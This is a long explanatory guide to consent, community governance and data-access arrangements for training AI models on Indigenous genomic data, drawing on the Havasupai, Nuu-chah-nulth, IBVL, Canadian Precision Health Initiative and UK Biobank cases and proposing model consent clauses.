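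Donors heard a narrower description of the study. Martin repeatedly told the tribal council that diabetes was the only purpose. Kevin Zuerlein, the psychiatrist who collected the first samples, recalled telling each person that the study was about diabetes, though he also mentioned schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. In 1991 a student, Daniel Benyshek, took over. He asked for consent only orally and described only diabetes research. Markow maintains that Benyshek did collect forms and that they went missing when she changed universities. If Benyshek is right, roughly half the donors never saw the broad wording.

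A developer who receives an old collection is likely to get only the consent form. It is worth asking the holder for the recruitment script, letters to the council, the ethics application and the names of the people who took the samples, though none of these is enough alone. The first Havasupai project that ASU's ethics board approved was the schizophrenia study, so anyone who checked only the board's file would have concluded that the donors had volunteered for schizophrenia research.

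### What the courts decided

In 2005 a federal court dismissed the claim that the researchers had failed to get informed consent. It reasoned that the donors had agreed to the blood draw and understood what it involved, so their consent was valid even if the researchers had obtained it by misrepresentation. It also rejected the privacy claims, because the donors had given the blood voluntarily. Drabiak-Syed objects that the court applied a rule about physical contact to a dispute about research, and that for the donors the "contact" was the whole project. The objection is persuasive, because nobody had complained about the blood draw itself.

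The claims for negligence and emotional distress survived and went back to the state courts, where a judge dismissed them in 2007. Anyone who sues a public body in Arizona must first send a letter that names a settlement amount and gives facts supporting it, and the judge found that the plaintiffs' letters did not support their amounts. The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in November 2008, with one judge dissenting, and a request for further review failed in April 2009. The majority ruled only on whether the letters were adequate, though it remarked that privacy invasions involving tissue samples naturally cause personal injury, even when people gave the samples voluntarily.

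The parties settled in April 2010, before any trial. According to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010), the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, about $17,000 each. It also agreed to return the blood and the research documents, end its approvals for research on the samples, and list every institution to which it had sent them. A separate five-year collaboration covered health, education and economic development, including a search for money to build a high school near the reservation. Getting the blood back mattered most to the tribe. By then 32 of the donors had died, and their families wanted to bury the blood.

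The Embryo Project Encyclopedia notes that the Havasupai case set no legal precedent. The settlement is a contract between the parties, and no judge decided whether the consent covered the later studies. The 2005 ruling came closest to a decision on consent, and it favoured the university. The case therefore does not make this kind of reuse unlawful, but the university spent seven years on the dispute and lost the samples.

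### The Nuu-chah-nulth blood and the Sanger dispute

The Nuu-chah-nulth are a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island. Their newspaper, Ha-Shilth-Sa, reported in *Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved studies in Genetic Anthropology* that Richard Ward, a geneticist at the University of British Columbia, took blood from 883 people between 1982 and 1985 to study arthritis. The consent form was much narrower than the Havasupai one. It allowed a search for genetic markers to test whether heredity played a part in rheumatic disease.

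Ward found no genetic link, and the donors never heard the result. He took the blood to the University of Utah in 1986 and later to Oxford, and he lent samples to other researchers. He won a $172,000 American grant for anthropological work on the blood and published estimates of how long the Nuu-chah-nulth had been a distinct people. *Nuu-chah-nulth blood returns to west coast* (Wiwchar, 2004) reports that Ward, while still drawing blood in one of the villages, told a BBC crew he was tracing the evolutionary history of First Nations.

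Ward apologised when the newspaper reached him. In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Ward Responds*, he explained that a new technique for studying mitochondrial DNA might have settled the arthritis question. He argued that the ancestry work was relevant because the Nuu-chah-nulth's great genetic diversity made it unlikely that a rare gene had spread among them and caused the disease. This may well be good science, but it also shows that the word "related" restricts researchers very little, because a geneticist can connect almost any study of a population to a disease in that population.

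Ward offered to destroy the samples, move them or keep them. They came back to British Columbia in January 2004, and the Nuu-chah-nulth formed a research ethics committee the same year. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Blood taken for research destroyed* reports that the committee had the remaining samples incinerated or otherwise disposed of as hospital waste in July 2013. The DNA data from the samples remained in GenBank, a public database in Maryland that researchers around the world were already using. A developer who trains on GenBank may therefore have Nuu-chah-nulth data without any consent form.

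The facts of the third dispute are less clear. Stellenbosch University in South Africa had shared DNA from Indigenous groups, including Nama people, with the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics laboratory near Cambridge. TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019) reports that the university gave the institute notice in March 2019 to return the samples and data and stop any commercial work with them. Whistleblowers had alleged that the institute was developing a commercial product from samples whose donors had agreed only to non-profit medical research.

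The Wellcome Sanger Institute denied this in *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*, citing reviews by an independent barrister and by intellectual property lawyers that found no wrongdoing. The institute says someone there proposed a commercial product, but it did not pursue the idea and earned nothing. In Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*, Stellenbosch says it received a written undertaking that the commercial activities had "stopped". Both statements can be true if the work never got beyond a proposal. By October 2019, Stellenbosch believed it had all its remaining samples back and was waiting for the data.

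The samples and data went back to Stellenbosch University, not to the Nama. The university had contacted the community for its support in principle, but finding a body that can speak for a whole people is hard in southern Africa. Kabata (2024), in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, describes the same problem among the San, who live across several countries. The South African San Council's remit covers only South Africa, and one study found that San people there made their own decisions without reference to it.

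When the H3Africa consortium designed a genotyping array, a chip that reads selected DNA variants, it chose 350 samples partly by consent category. It accepted only samples with unrestricted consent or with consent to general research that did not bar for-profit use. Any developer with record-level consent codes can quickly apply the same filter, though the codes can only reflect what was on the consent forms.

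### How the IBVL obtained its 596 samples

The Indigenous Background Variant Library (IBVL) in Canada also reuses old samples. It lists how common each DNA variant is among Indigenous people without a severe genetic condition, and doctors use it to rule out harmless variants when they diagnose rare diseases. The library's current version uses 596 samples from First Nations people who had joined a heart study, the Canadian Alliance for Healthy Hearts and Minds, according to the Silent Genomes Project's *IBVL Resource Document* (2026). These donors had already consented to genetic research.

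The project did not treat that consent as sufficient. It spent five years discussing the idea with the communities and transferred samples only from those that approved. It also set up an Indigenous-led committee to oversee the library, with representatives from the heart study's communities on it. The committee must approve any research. Nobody may use the library to measure Indigenous ancestry, trace geographical origins, challenge cultural beliefs or seek patents. The project keeps no biobank and uses the samples only for sequencing.

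The Silent Genomes Project's *Cultural Awareness Guide for those working with Indigenous Genomic Data* (2024) treats every secondary use as unauthorised unless the consent expressly allows it. This rule comes from "DNA on loan", the idea that a researcher holds DNA only for the purpose the donor agreed to. Where a donor has agreed to "future research", the community or its representatives must still approve each project.

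Five years is a long time for a company, and 596 people from some First Nations cannot represent all Indigenous people in Canada. Métis and Inuit leaders are still in talks about joining the project. But its samples remain in use, unlike the Havasupai and Nuu-chah-nulth collections.

### Whether broad consent and de-identification are enough

There is a serious case that the IBVL did more than it needed to. An adult who signs a broad consent form has made a choice, and a committee that overrides it arguably disrespects her. Removing her name protects her from the main personal risk. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* acknowledges that exempting de-identified samples from the rules helps researchers share data while limiting the harm from leaks of personal information. In a 2003 case about a genetic test for Canavan disease, a Florida court worried that stronger consent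 duties would discourage medical research and give donors "dead-hand" control over it.

One argument against requiring new approval for every old collection is that developers may leave Indigenous data out, and Indigenous patients will then get worse models. Another is that training a model on a million unlabelled genomes produces no published finding about any tribe, so it is hard to see whom it stigmatises.

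Removing identifiers from the samples would not have prevented the worst harm in the Havasupai case. The claim that 7% of the tribe has schizophrenia reflects on every member, and a donor who gives broad consent cannot accept that risk for the others.

De-identification also protects donors less than the term suggests. Drabiak-Syed cites work showing that 75 DNA variants are enough to link a coded genome to its donor if someone has another sample from that person. The National Institutes of Health removed some pooled genetic data from public access in 2008 because of similar findings. Deleting the tribe's name as well reduces the risk of stigma, but the tribe then loses track of its data and nobody can check whether the finished model works for its members.

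The objection that reuse could harm a group is stronger for genomes from a named nation than for unlabelled hospital scans. A million unlabelled genomes fall somewhere in between, because even if the developer publishes no findings about a tribe, a customer who fine-tunes the model for ancestry testing might.

Broad consent can work if somebody other than the researcher decides what it covers. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review of 38 guidelines, found that some simply recommended broad consent for "future research", which leaves researchers to decide what that covers. Grady and colleagues, quoted in NIH slides, suggest extra limits for groups that may find topics such as human evolution sensitive. The Silent Genomes rule is better than a fixed list of limits, because a form written in 1990 could not have listed the uses of a genomic model.

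Researchers who ignore the objection also risk losing the collection. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the legal scholar Hank Greely recalls that Texas stored about 5 million newborn blood spots and let the FBI use them for population statistics without the parents' consent. After a lawsuit, the state had to incinerate all the spots.

### A test for an old collection

The test below compares what participants agreed to with what the developer plans to do. It needs written answers, with the evidence for each.

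| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What purpose did people agree to? | Every version of the form, and any consent codes | The model's task goes beyond that purpose |
| What did they understand? | Scripts, letters to the council, staff who took the samples | The spoken explanation was narrower than the form |
| What could the work imply about the group? | Size of the nation, labels in the data, sensitive topics | A finding would reflect on a named people |
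| What could anyone do with the model? | Licence, release plan, possible fine-tuning | The developer can't prevent uses that people would refuse |

If the consent form differs from what people understood when they agreed, the developer should follow whichever allows less. The developer can rely on the original consent if there are no warning signs and the nation's authority does not object. If there is a warning sign on either of the first two questions, the developer needs to ask for consent again. If there are concerns only on the last two, changing the model may be enough, for example by dropping a sensitive task or keeping the parameters private, but the nation should judge whether it is.

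A waiver of consent is a fallback for when nobody can find the participants. Both the nation's authority and the ethics committee should approve it. If the nation asks for its samples or data back, the holder should return them. If nobody can identify an authority, the records should stay out of the training data.

### A diabetes cohort and a general-purpose genomic model

Suppose a university took blood from 1,000 people in 2009, 600 from Nation A and 400 from Nation B. The consent form covered "research on diabetes and related conditions". A company wants to use the genomes to train a general-purpose genomic model, which learns to predict hidden stretches of DNA from the DNA around them. The company plans to publish the model's parameters, which would let other companies fine-tune it for any task.

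"Related conditions" might cover kidney disease and perhaps heart disease. It does not cover schizophrenia or ancestry, but customers could fine-tune the model for either. The nurse who took the blood remembers telling people that it would help with diabetes in their community. Both nations are small, so a published claim about their origins or mental health would reflect on every member. Once the model's parameters are public, the company can't stop anyone from producing such a claim. The proposal raises concerns under all four questions.

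A waiver of consent is not a good option, because the university still works with both nations' clinics and can reach most of the donors. If the university removes the names, the Common Rule may not apply, but Nation A's research code covers de-identified data. The company therefore asks again with a narrower proposal. It will keep the model's parameters private, license the model only for health uses, and ban ancestry and psychiatric work by contract.

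Nation A's council approves this. The university writes to the 600 donors and learns that 50 have died. Of the other 550, 420 agree, 40 refuse and 90 do not reply. Silence isn't consent, so the company can use 420 genomes. It could also use the 140 from donors who died or did not reply, for a total of 560, but only if the council and the ethics committee both approved a waiver. Even with a waiver, it could not use the genomes of the 40 who refused.

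Nation B's council rejects the general model but would accept a model for diabetes alone. All 400 of its genomes stay out of the general model. The company can still use them for a separate diabetes model, because the original consent covers that purpose and the council has agreed. If the company makes the diabetes model by fine-tuning a copy of the general model, it must keep the copy separate. Merging the updated parameters back would let Nation B's data shape the general model.

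The letter to Nation A's donors needs one more sentence on what happens if they change their minds. The company can delete a genome from its files at any time, but it may be unable to remove what the model has already learned from that genome, and donors should know this before they answer.

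## Asking for consent to new collection

Developers who collect new data can settle most of these questions before anyone gives a sample. They need approval from the community's authority and consent from each participant, and both have to cover the model trained on the data as well as the data itself.

### How community approval and individual consent fit together

Maui Hudson, a Māori researcher, and colleagues argue that individual consent and community agreement deal with different risks. Individuals weigh the risks to themselves, such as a leak of their records, while those governing for the community weigh the risks to the group, such as a stigmatising finding or a claim about the group's origins.

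Suppose a genomic study of a nation with 400 members has a 5% chance of producing a finding that damages the nation's reputation. A woman deciding whether to join might reasonably accept that risk for a free health check. If 60 people join, the other 340 face the same risk without getting a health check or being asked. A council that reviews the study can take those 340 people into account. Lee (2021), whose argument appears in a commentary excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that research ethics relies too heavily on individual consent to meet Indigenous expectations about who governs samples.

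Researchers should get community approval before asking individuals for consent, because a council may ask for changes that would make signed forms out of date. Each participant's form should name the body that approved the study, the date of approval and the conditions the body set. A person can still refuse to join a study that their council supports.

### The dispute over the Canadian Precision Health Initiative

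The Canadian Precision Health Initiative (CPHI) started before its organisers had settled who would govern Indigenous data. Genome Canada, which funds genomics research, launched it in March 2025 with $81 million from the federal government and expected partners to bring the total to $200 million. The Pan-Canadian Genome Library (PCGL), a national database, holds the genomes. Genome Canada lists working with academia and industry on "AI-powered tools" among the initiative's aims, so participants' genomes may well end up in training sets.

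The Assembly of First Nations (AFN), a national organisation of First Nations chiefs, objected that September, when its assembly in Winnipeg adopted resolution 16/2025 with five votes against and five abstentions. *Opposition to the Canadian Precision Health Initiative* (2025) opposes using First Nations genomes within the initiative's current structure where this has gone ahead without meaningful consultation or consent. It also calls on the federal government to pause collecting and using those genomes until First Nations have formal mechanisms for governance, consent and accountability. Individual First Nations remain free to join on their own terms.

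Genome Canada replied that it supported the resolution's aims. Its *AFN resolution on genomic data sovereignty*, which refers to the resolution as number 11, promised to develop governance jointly with Indigenous leaders. Until that governance existed, Indigenous participants' data would stay with the projects that collected it. The reply did not announce a pause in collection.

Chiefs in British Columbia took a narrower position on 30 October 2025. The BC Assembly of First Nations' *First Nations Data Sovereignty and Governance in the Canadian Precision Health Initiative* (2025) asks for a pause in transfers to the PCGL but would let projects continue to sequence genomes. In the first recital, the chiefs warn that communities left out of genomic research will fall further behind as medicine comes to depend on it. They would accept the governance structure that the Silent Genomes Project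 uses for the IBVL as a solution.

By May 2026, Genome Canada had accepted some of the criticism. In *Data from Indigenous Peoples in the Canadian Precision Health Initiative*, it responds to the criticism that Indigenous governance cannot be secondary or deferred by writing, "We agree and recognize gaps in our approach". It explains that individual projects and the database first handled Indigenous data governance themselves, without a framework for the whole initiative, and that consultation had to compete with funding and research timelines. This explanation is plausible, but Genome Canada launched the initiative and had some control over those timelines.

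### Testing the four options for Indigenous participants

The same page gives Indigenous participants four choices.

| Option | Where the data goes | Indigenous identifiers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays with the research project | Up to the project | Researchers hold the data |
| 2 | The PCGL | Removed | The nation loses track of its members' data |
| 3 | The IBVL | Kept | The library covers only some First Nations |
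| 4 | Both libraries | Removed in the PCGL, kept in the IBVL | The PCGL copy has the weakness of option 2 |

Option 1 keeps a genome out of any national database. Genome Canada requires every project to uphold OCAP and the national research ethics policy, which has a chapter on First Nations, Inuit and Métis research. The researchers still hold the data, which may not satisfy OCAP's principle of possession. The option also doesn't restrict what the team does with the genome, so the project could still use it to train a model.

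Option 2 has the most serious problem. Genome Canada removes all Indigenous identifiers before sharing so that the data is "not directly identifiable". Some people may prefer to contribute without a label, and removing it lowers the risk of stigma. But, as with old samples, the nation loses track of its members' data, and nobody can check a model's accuracy for those members. Removing the label also hinders the nation more than a misuser, because anyone with suitable reference genomes could estimate ancestry from the DNA itself.

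Indigenous people make up about 5% of Canada's population. If they joined the initiative at that rate, they would contribute about 5,000 of the 100,000 genomes, and if half of them chose option 2, the PCGL would receive about 2,500 Indigenous genomes without labels. A developer who inventoried the library couldn't identify any of these as Indigenous. If a nation with 30 members in that group later refused AI training, the library couldn't identify their records, and the original projects could do so only if they had kept a key.

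A better design would store the label in a separate file that only an Indigenous-governed body could open. Researchers would see an unlabelled genome, but that body could still count a nation's records, test a model on them or withdraw them. Until the PCGL has something like this, the consent form for option 2 should explain that the participant's nation may be unable to find or protect her data.

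Option 3 offers the strongest Indigenous governance. The SG-IBVL Governance Committee's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) makes working with the national initiative conditional on the library keeping its own governance framework unchanged. In 2025 the committee reviewed one manuscript and two health research proposals that used the library's data, and approved all three. Three decisions are too few to judge the committee by, but they suggest that Indigenous review can approve research as well as block it.

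The library is still small, with four First Nations communities contributing to its first version, according to the Silent Genomes Project's *Indigenous Background Variant Library (IBVL) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Those communities approved the transfer of their members' samples beforehand, whereas option 3 lets an individual choose the library for herself. The project is still developing an ethical process for individuals who join this way. An AI developer also gains little from this option, because the library releases only variant frequencies and bars commercial use.

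Under Option 4, the IBVL's protections don't apply to the copy of a participant's data in the PCGL, so for most purposes her data has only the protection of the weaker arrangement. If she withdraws, she has to withdraw from both.

All four options are choices for individuals, so a nation that opposes the initiative can't use them to keep its members' genomes out of the PCGL, although the AFN had asked for governance by nations. The British Columbia chiefs' resolution is closer to Genome Canada's approach, because it accepts consent from "communities and/or individuals as appropriate to the project". None of the options lets a participant agree to medical research but refuse AI training.

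Options 2 and 4 also seem to conflict with Genome Canada's promise to keep the data with projects until formal governance existed. Genome Canada may regard the PCGL's Indigenous Genetics Circle as that governance. The circle, which includes Elders, Knowledge Keepers, community members and international experts, oversees policies and procedures, but Genome Canada doesn't describe it as having a veto. Genome Canada may add more options, though it says they would be for participants in future phases. A project that enrols people now should therefore promise in its own consent form to offer them any new options too.

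### Developments since mid-2026

Chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations (AFN) returned to the subject at their assembly in Ottawa on 14–16 July 2026. Draft resolution 09/2026, in the AFN's *Revised On-Time Draft Resolutions* (2026), objects that the initiative's first phase generates genomes, while data governance is part of a second phase due to start in 2026. The draft's preamble calls for First Nations governance before any further collection, sharing or analysis.

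The draft relies partly on an article in *Nature Communications* by Jessica Kolopenuk, a research leader at the First Nations University of Canada. According to the university's *Indigenous Research Impacts National Assembly* (2026), her central argument is that governance must come before the collection and use of First Nations genomes. The draft also cites her warning that requiring deposits in a national database and giving industry access may limit Indigenous peoples' ability to decide who uses their data.

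The draft's instructions are milder than its preamble. They direct the AFN to work with Genome Canada and the PCGL on First Nations governance and to seek long-term federal funding for it. They don't repeat the call for a pause, though resolution 16/2025 would remain in place. This looks like a move from opposition towards negotiation.

It is unclear whether the chiefs adopted this draft or a separate one on protecting First Nations knowledge and data in the era of AI. The Assembly of First Nations' *AFN Annual General Assembly* (2026) bulletin of 6 August reports that they passed 38 of 58 resolutions, but it doesn't list them all, and staff were still finalising and translating the texts. A developer should check the published resolutions before treating either draft as AFN policy. Whether or not they passed, a project that recruits First Nations participants has good reason to seek a written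 agreement with each nation, which the 2025 resolution expressly allows for.

### All of Us and tribal consultation

The American programme All of Us also recruited individuals first, and critics objected that it was collecting Native American DNA without consulting tribal leaders. The National Institutes of Health formally consulted tribes only after enrolment had begun. By then tribes could still influence how researchers used the DNA, but could no longer decide whether the programme should start collecting it.

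The criticism also led to a different model outside the programme. *Free and prior informed consent and Indigenous data* (2026), an Animikii News River newsletter, describes how the Native BioData Consortium and a team at the University of California, San Diego, worked with the Cheyenne River Sioux to build a prototype called b-IDS. It stores a community's decisions about genomic research on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. The team set out to build a tool for storing data, but it became a record of who agreed to what, and why.

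A blockchain record of consent would have helped in the Havasupai case, where the two sides disagreed about what the donors had been told. But it can't stop anyone who already has a copy of the data from training on it. It is also a poor place for participants' names, since nobody could delete them. A blockchain is most useful where the parties don't trust each other. Otherwise, an ordinary signed log may be enough.

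### The PCGL and IBVL consent template

The Pan-Canadian Genome Library (PCGL) and the Indigenous Background Variant Library have jointly produced a Consent Template to Support Indigenous Data Sovereignty, which gives Indigenous people and communities the option of placing their data under Indigenous governance. According to the library's *PCGL Documents* page, any Canadian Precision Health Initiative project can use the template, as can any other project that plans to submit data to the PCGL.

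The page describes the template as a way to decide who holds and oversees data. The description doesn't mention AI, so a developer shouldn't assume that a signed template permits model training. The current version may need extra clauses, and the body that governs the data should approve them before anyone signs.

### Clauses for training a model

Canadian research ethics policy sets requirements for broad consent. Under University of Regina guidance, participants need to know, among other things, whether their data could go to researchers not bound by the policy and whether the project might link it to other records. If the data will train a model, participants need similar explanations about the model's parameters. The wording below is for a hypothetical diabetes study.

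A consent request can specify the kind of model the data will train: "We will use your genome to train a model that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes. We will not use it to train a general model."

A single-purpose predictive model gives one kind of answer, so a participant can judge what she is agreeing to. A general generative model can produce new text, images or DNA sequences, and users can adapt it to tasks the developer never considered. It can also sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data. If the developer wants to build both, the consent form should have a separate yes or no for each.

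**Commercial use.** "A company may sell this model to hospitals and clinics. It may not sell it to insurers, employers or ancestry-testing services."

Genomic consent forms often warn participants that companies may develop products from their data without sharing the profits with them. This warning is honest, but it treats profit sharing as settled between the company and the individual. The community should negotiate any return before recruitment starts, and the form should tell participants the agreed terms. The developer must also include the consent form's limits in its contracts with partners, because partners never sign the form. Health Translation Queensland's *Indigenous Data Clause Templates Guidance* has model contract clauses on Indigenous data sovereignty and intellectual property.

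**Release of parameters.** "We will keep the model on our own servers. Hospitals can send it a patient's data and receive a prediction, but we will not publish its parameters."

The clause on publication is the most important one for a general model, because publication can't be undone. Agreement to research, or even to commercial use, shouldn't count as agreement to publication.

**New purposes.** "If we want the model to do anything other than predict diabetes risk, we will first ask your nation's research committee. We will also ask you again if the new purpose is not about diabetes or its complications."

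The form should explain what counts as new. Fine-tuning the model for another disease counts, as does merging its parameters into another model or using its answers to train another model. The request can be short. The research form from the Silent Genomes Project (2026) asks for a plain-language summary of up to 250 words and asks whether the researchers created the project in partnership with Indigenous patients, families or communities.

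The same clause should cover a sale or bankruptcy, since the model may pass to a new owner as an asset. The IBVL committee's terms of reference, from the Silent Genomes Project (2025), include an expectation that a process will protect the data even if the library is dissolved. A company could promise to delete the model unless the nation accepts the new owner.

**Withdrawal.** "You can withdraw at any time. If we have already trained the model, we will delete your genome and leave it out of later versions, but the current version may still contain some information from it."

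What the developer can do depends on when the participant withdraws:

| When she withdraws | What the developer can do | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Delete her record from the training set | Nothing further is needed if no copies remain |
| After training, with private parameters | Delete her record, retrain without it or retire the model | That deleting the record alone removes its influence |
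| After publishing the parameters | Delete her record and ask users to stop using the model | That it can find or change every copy |

The community agreement needs its own withdrawal clause. It should state whether the nation can withdraw all its members' data at once, and what then happens to the data of members who want to stay in.

**Return of results.** "We will tell you if we find something important to your health, unless you ask us not to. We will give your nation the study's results, including how accurate the model is for the nation's members, 60 days before we publish them."

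Individual results and community results need separate treatment. A gene variant that raises one woman's risk of cancer may also matter to her sister, so the form should ask whether and how she wants relatives to know. For community results, the agreement should state whether the nation can only comment during the 60 days or can also stop publication. The agreement should also promise to report results even if the study fails, since the Nuu-chah-nulth donors never heard that the search for an arthritis gene had found nothing.

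These clauses lengthen forms that are already long. The Silent Genomes Project's *Information and Consent Form* (2019) for adults is 15 pages. A one-page summary of the model clauses would help, as would a script for the staff who explain them. The developer should keep both with the signed forms.

### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

The clauses can be part of a broad, tiered or dynamic consent. Broad consent covers future uses with a single agreement, while tiered consent lets people accept some uses and refuse others when they join. With dynamic consent, researchers keep in touch with participants, often through a website, so that participants can answer new requests and change earlier choices. Canadian policy requires a simple form of tiering, with separate options for joining a study and for storing data for unspecified future research.

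Suppose 1,000 people join the diabetes study. With broad consent for "future health research", the developer can use all 1,000 genomes for any model that the committee allows. With tiered consent, perhaps 900 accept the diabetes predictor, 550 of those also accept a general model, and 200 of those accept published parameters. The developer can still build a good predictor, but has only 200 genomes for a general model with published parameters. Broad consent would have let the developer use the other 800 people's genomes in that model despite their objections.

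With dynamic consent, the developer might write to all 1,000 people three years later about a model for kidney disease. If 480 agree, 120 refuse and 400 don't reply, it can use 480 genomes. Those who reply may be younger or have better internet access than those who don't, so the kidney model could be less accurate for Elders. Telephone calls and visits by local health workers would reduce this problem, but they cost more than a website.

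Dynamic consent also works better for data than for models. If a participant changes her settings in June, a model trained in March will still reflect her earlier answer. The developer should fix the list of consenting participants on a stated date before each training run, and tell participants when the next run will be. Interest in this approach extends beyond Canada. *Entwined Processes* (2021), a commentary on consent and governance in Indigenous genomics, cites an analysis of dynamic consent for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander genetic collections in Australia.

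Most projects should probably combine several forms of consent. Tiered choices at enrolment should cover anything the developer can't undo, especially publishing the model's parameters. The community's committee can decide on small changes, such as updating the diabetes model with new data. For a large change, such as moving from diabetes to mental health, the developer needs to ask the committee and every participant again.

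### Whether a community can refuse for a member who wants to take part

A woman with cancer may want to join a study that her nation has refused. The case for letting her join is strong, because the records are about her body and she may hope that the research will help her or her daughters. The refusal may harm the few members with her disease far more than it harms the council. The British Columbia chiefs' warning about widening health gaps also applies to her.

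In the United States, a tribe often has little legal power to stop a member from consenting to data collection outside its territory. According to *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science*, a recognised tribe's free exercise of data sovereignty generally ends at the borders of its land base, unless a federal statute or court ruling provides otherwise. A city hospital that accepts the member's consent may therefore be acting lawfully, even if the tribe objects.

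The nation can reply that her genome also exposes relatives who never signed the form, since she shares, on average, half of her DNA with each parent, child and full sibling. Individual recruitment can also weaken a nation's bargaining position. A nation may refuse because the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, and may hope to get better terms, but the developer has little reason to negotiate if it can recruit 60 members one at a time in the city.

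Defenders of the nation's veto can also point out that an ethics committee may reject a study that volunteers want to join, and few people think this violates the volunteers' rights. The comparison is useful, but an ethics committee's rejection stops the study for everyone, whereas a nation's refusal may exclude a willing citizen while her non-Indigenous neighbour takes part. She loses the opportunity because of her citizenship, so the veto needs a justification specific to the nation.

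A nation's refusal justifies overriding its members' individual consent when the study is about the nation. If researchers recruit on its land, use its clinic or report results for it by name, the refusal should stop the study there, even if some members want to join. The justification is much weaker when a city hospital invites every cancer patient to help train a single-purpose model on scans and doesn't analyse the results by nation. In that case the hospital should tell a patient from the nation that her nation has refused and why, and then accept her decision.

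Genomes need more caution, especially for a general model with public parameters, because the patient's relatives share the risk and nobody can reverse the release. The developer should leave her genome out of that model unless her nation agrees. The hospital should also record her nation in a protected file, separate from the training set, so that the nation's committee can still check how the hospital uses its members' data. Her treatment must not depend on any of this, and if she needs a genetic test, her doctor can order it as part of her care.

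## Deciding where the data is kept and who may train on it

A nation that agrees to a model still has to decide where its records stay during training and what the developer can take away afterwards. The table lists the main arrangements from least to most community control.

| Arrangement | What leaves the site | How a breach would show | Can the nation stop further training? |
|---|---|---|---|
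| Open release | Every record | It wouldn't, because anyone may copy the data | No |
| Download under contract | Every record the project needs | A copy turns up in public, or someone reports it | Only if every recipient deletes its copy |
| Secure research environment | Results that pass a check | Access logs and output checks | Yes, except with models already exported |
| Federated learning | Changes to the model's parameters | Local logs, which may miss a leak through the parameters | Yes, if it controls the local server |
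| Library run by an Indigenous body | Answers to individual queries | A log of every lookup | Yes |

### Open release

The Nuu-chah-nulth DNA data remains in GenBank, an open database, so a developer can download it and train on it without asking anyone. The nation has no list of who has copies, so it can't tell when someone misuses the data or ask everyone to stop.

Open release lets small laboratories work on the same data as large companies and check their results. However, the Animikii News River newsletter quotes the scholar Chris Andersen's warning that democratising knowledge "may seem like it's great for everyone" but may not be great from an Indigenous perspective. Open release is a reasonable choice for a description of a dataset, or for summary statistics that the nation wants people to use, but a poor one for individual records, because nobody can reverse it.

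### Download under contract

UK Biobank, though not an Indigenous collection, is a good test of how well contracts control shared data. It holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers, and from 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified records. Each applicant described a project, UK Biobank checked the applicant, and the applicant's institution signed a three-year agreement. The researcher worked on the institution's computers and had to delete the data when the project ended.

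UK Biobank couldn't see what happened to a file after it was downloaded. According to the oversight committee report published in June (UK Biobank, 2026), about 1,500 institutions could download data under the old system. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they deleted their data after their agreements ended. The agreement allowed audits, but the committee still had to recommend an audit programme.

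Journals commonly require researchers to publish their code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded copies of participants' data along with it. Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* describes a Guardian investigation of these uploads to GitHub, a site for sharing code. UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file held hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

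UK Biobank replied that the files contained no names, and that it knows of no participant whom an outsider has identified without that person's cooperation. The Guardian had identified one volunteer from two easily known facts. Rocher and Morley argue that the risk is real because individual records in such datasets are often unique. The risk is greater for a small nation. In a nation of 400, about five people share any given birth year, so knowing someone's birth year and one operation they had would often be enough to identify them.

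UK Biobank now searches GitHub, Hugging Face (where developers publish models and datasets) and similar sites every day. It also reports in its statement on the uploads that it suspended a major American university's access because of one careless researcher. These measures may catch a table of participants' records, but they would probably miss a model trained on that table.

### Secure research environments

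In a secure research environment, which British institutions often call a trusted research environment, the developer works on the data where it is stored. The developer logs in, uploads code or a pre-trained model, trains the model on the environment's computers and asks to take out the results. A reviewer or a program checks the results for individual records before releasing them.

UK Biobank opened such a platform to all researchers in 2021 and made it the default in 2024. It blocked downloads of its own data files but let researchers download their analyses. Nobody checked whether those analyses contained participants' records, so someone could alter a table of records, save it as a result and download it. In March 2026, the privacy campaign group medConfidential had already complained about the apparent lack of output checks in its *Annex 4 UK Biobank*.

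On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings. Most offered analysis help or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these was advertised as covering all 500,000 people. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

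Staff matched the identifiers in screenshots and samples to particular research projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered to use the data had got in through a colleague's account. One was a postgraduate student and the other a temporary employee. UK Biobank couldn't verify these explanations independently, and it has no clear explanation for the third case. It believes that all three sellers exported the data from the secure platform, and that the listings therefore didn't come from the old downloads. Moving data to a secure platform doesn't protect it if nobody checks what users export.

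UK Biobank learned of the listings from the email because its own monitoring had not detected them. The company that runs the platform checks for unusual downloads only after they happen. UK Biobank began emailing participants on 28 April, two weeks after the tip, and the oversight committee concluded that this was too slow. In June, it was still going through access logs that dated back to mid-2024 and might be incomplete. A nation should ask who reads the logs, how often, and how many hours the operator has to report a breach.

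UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. Checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers to expect a phased reopening, with no downloads of results at first, then limited manual checks, and automated checks in early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also describes controls on uploads, which matter because outside data can help someone identify participants.

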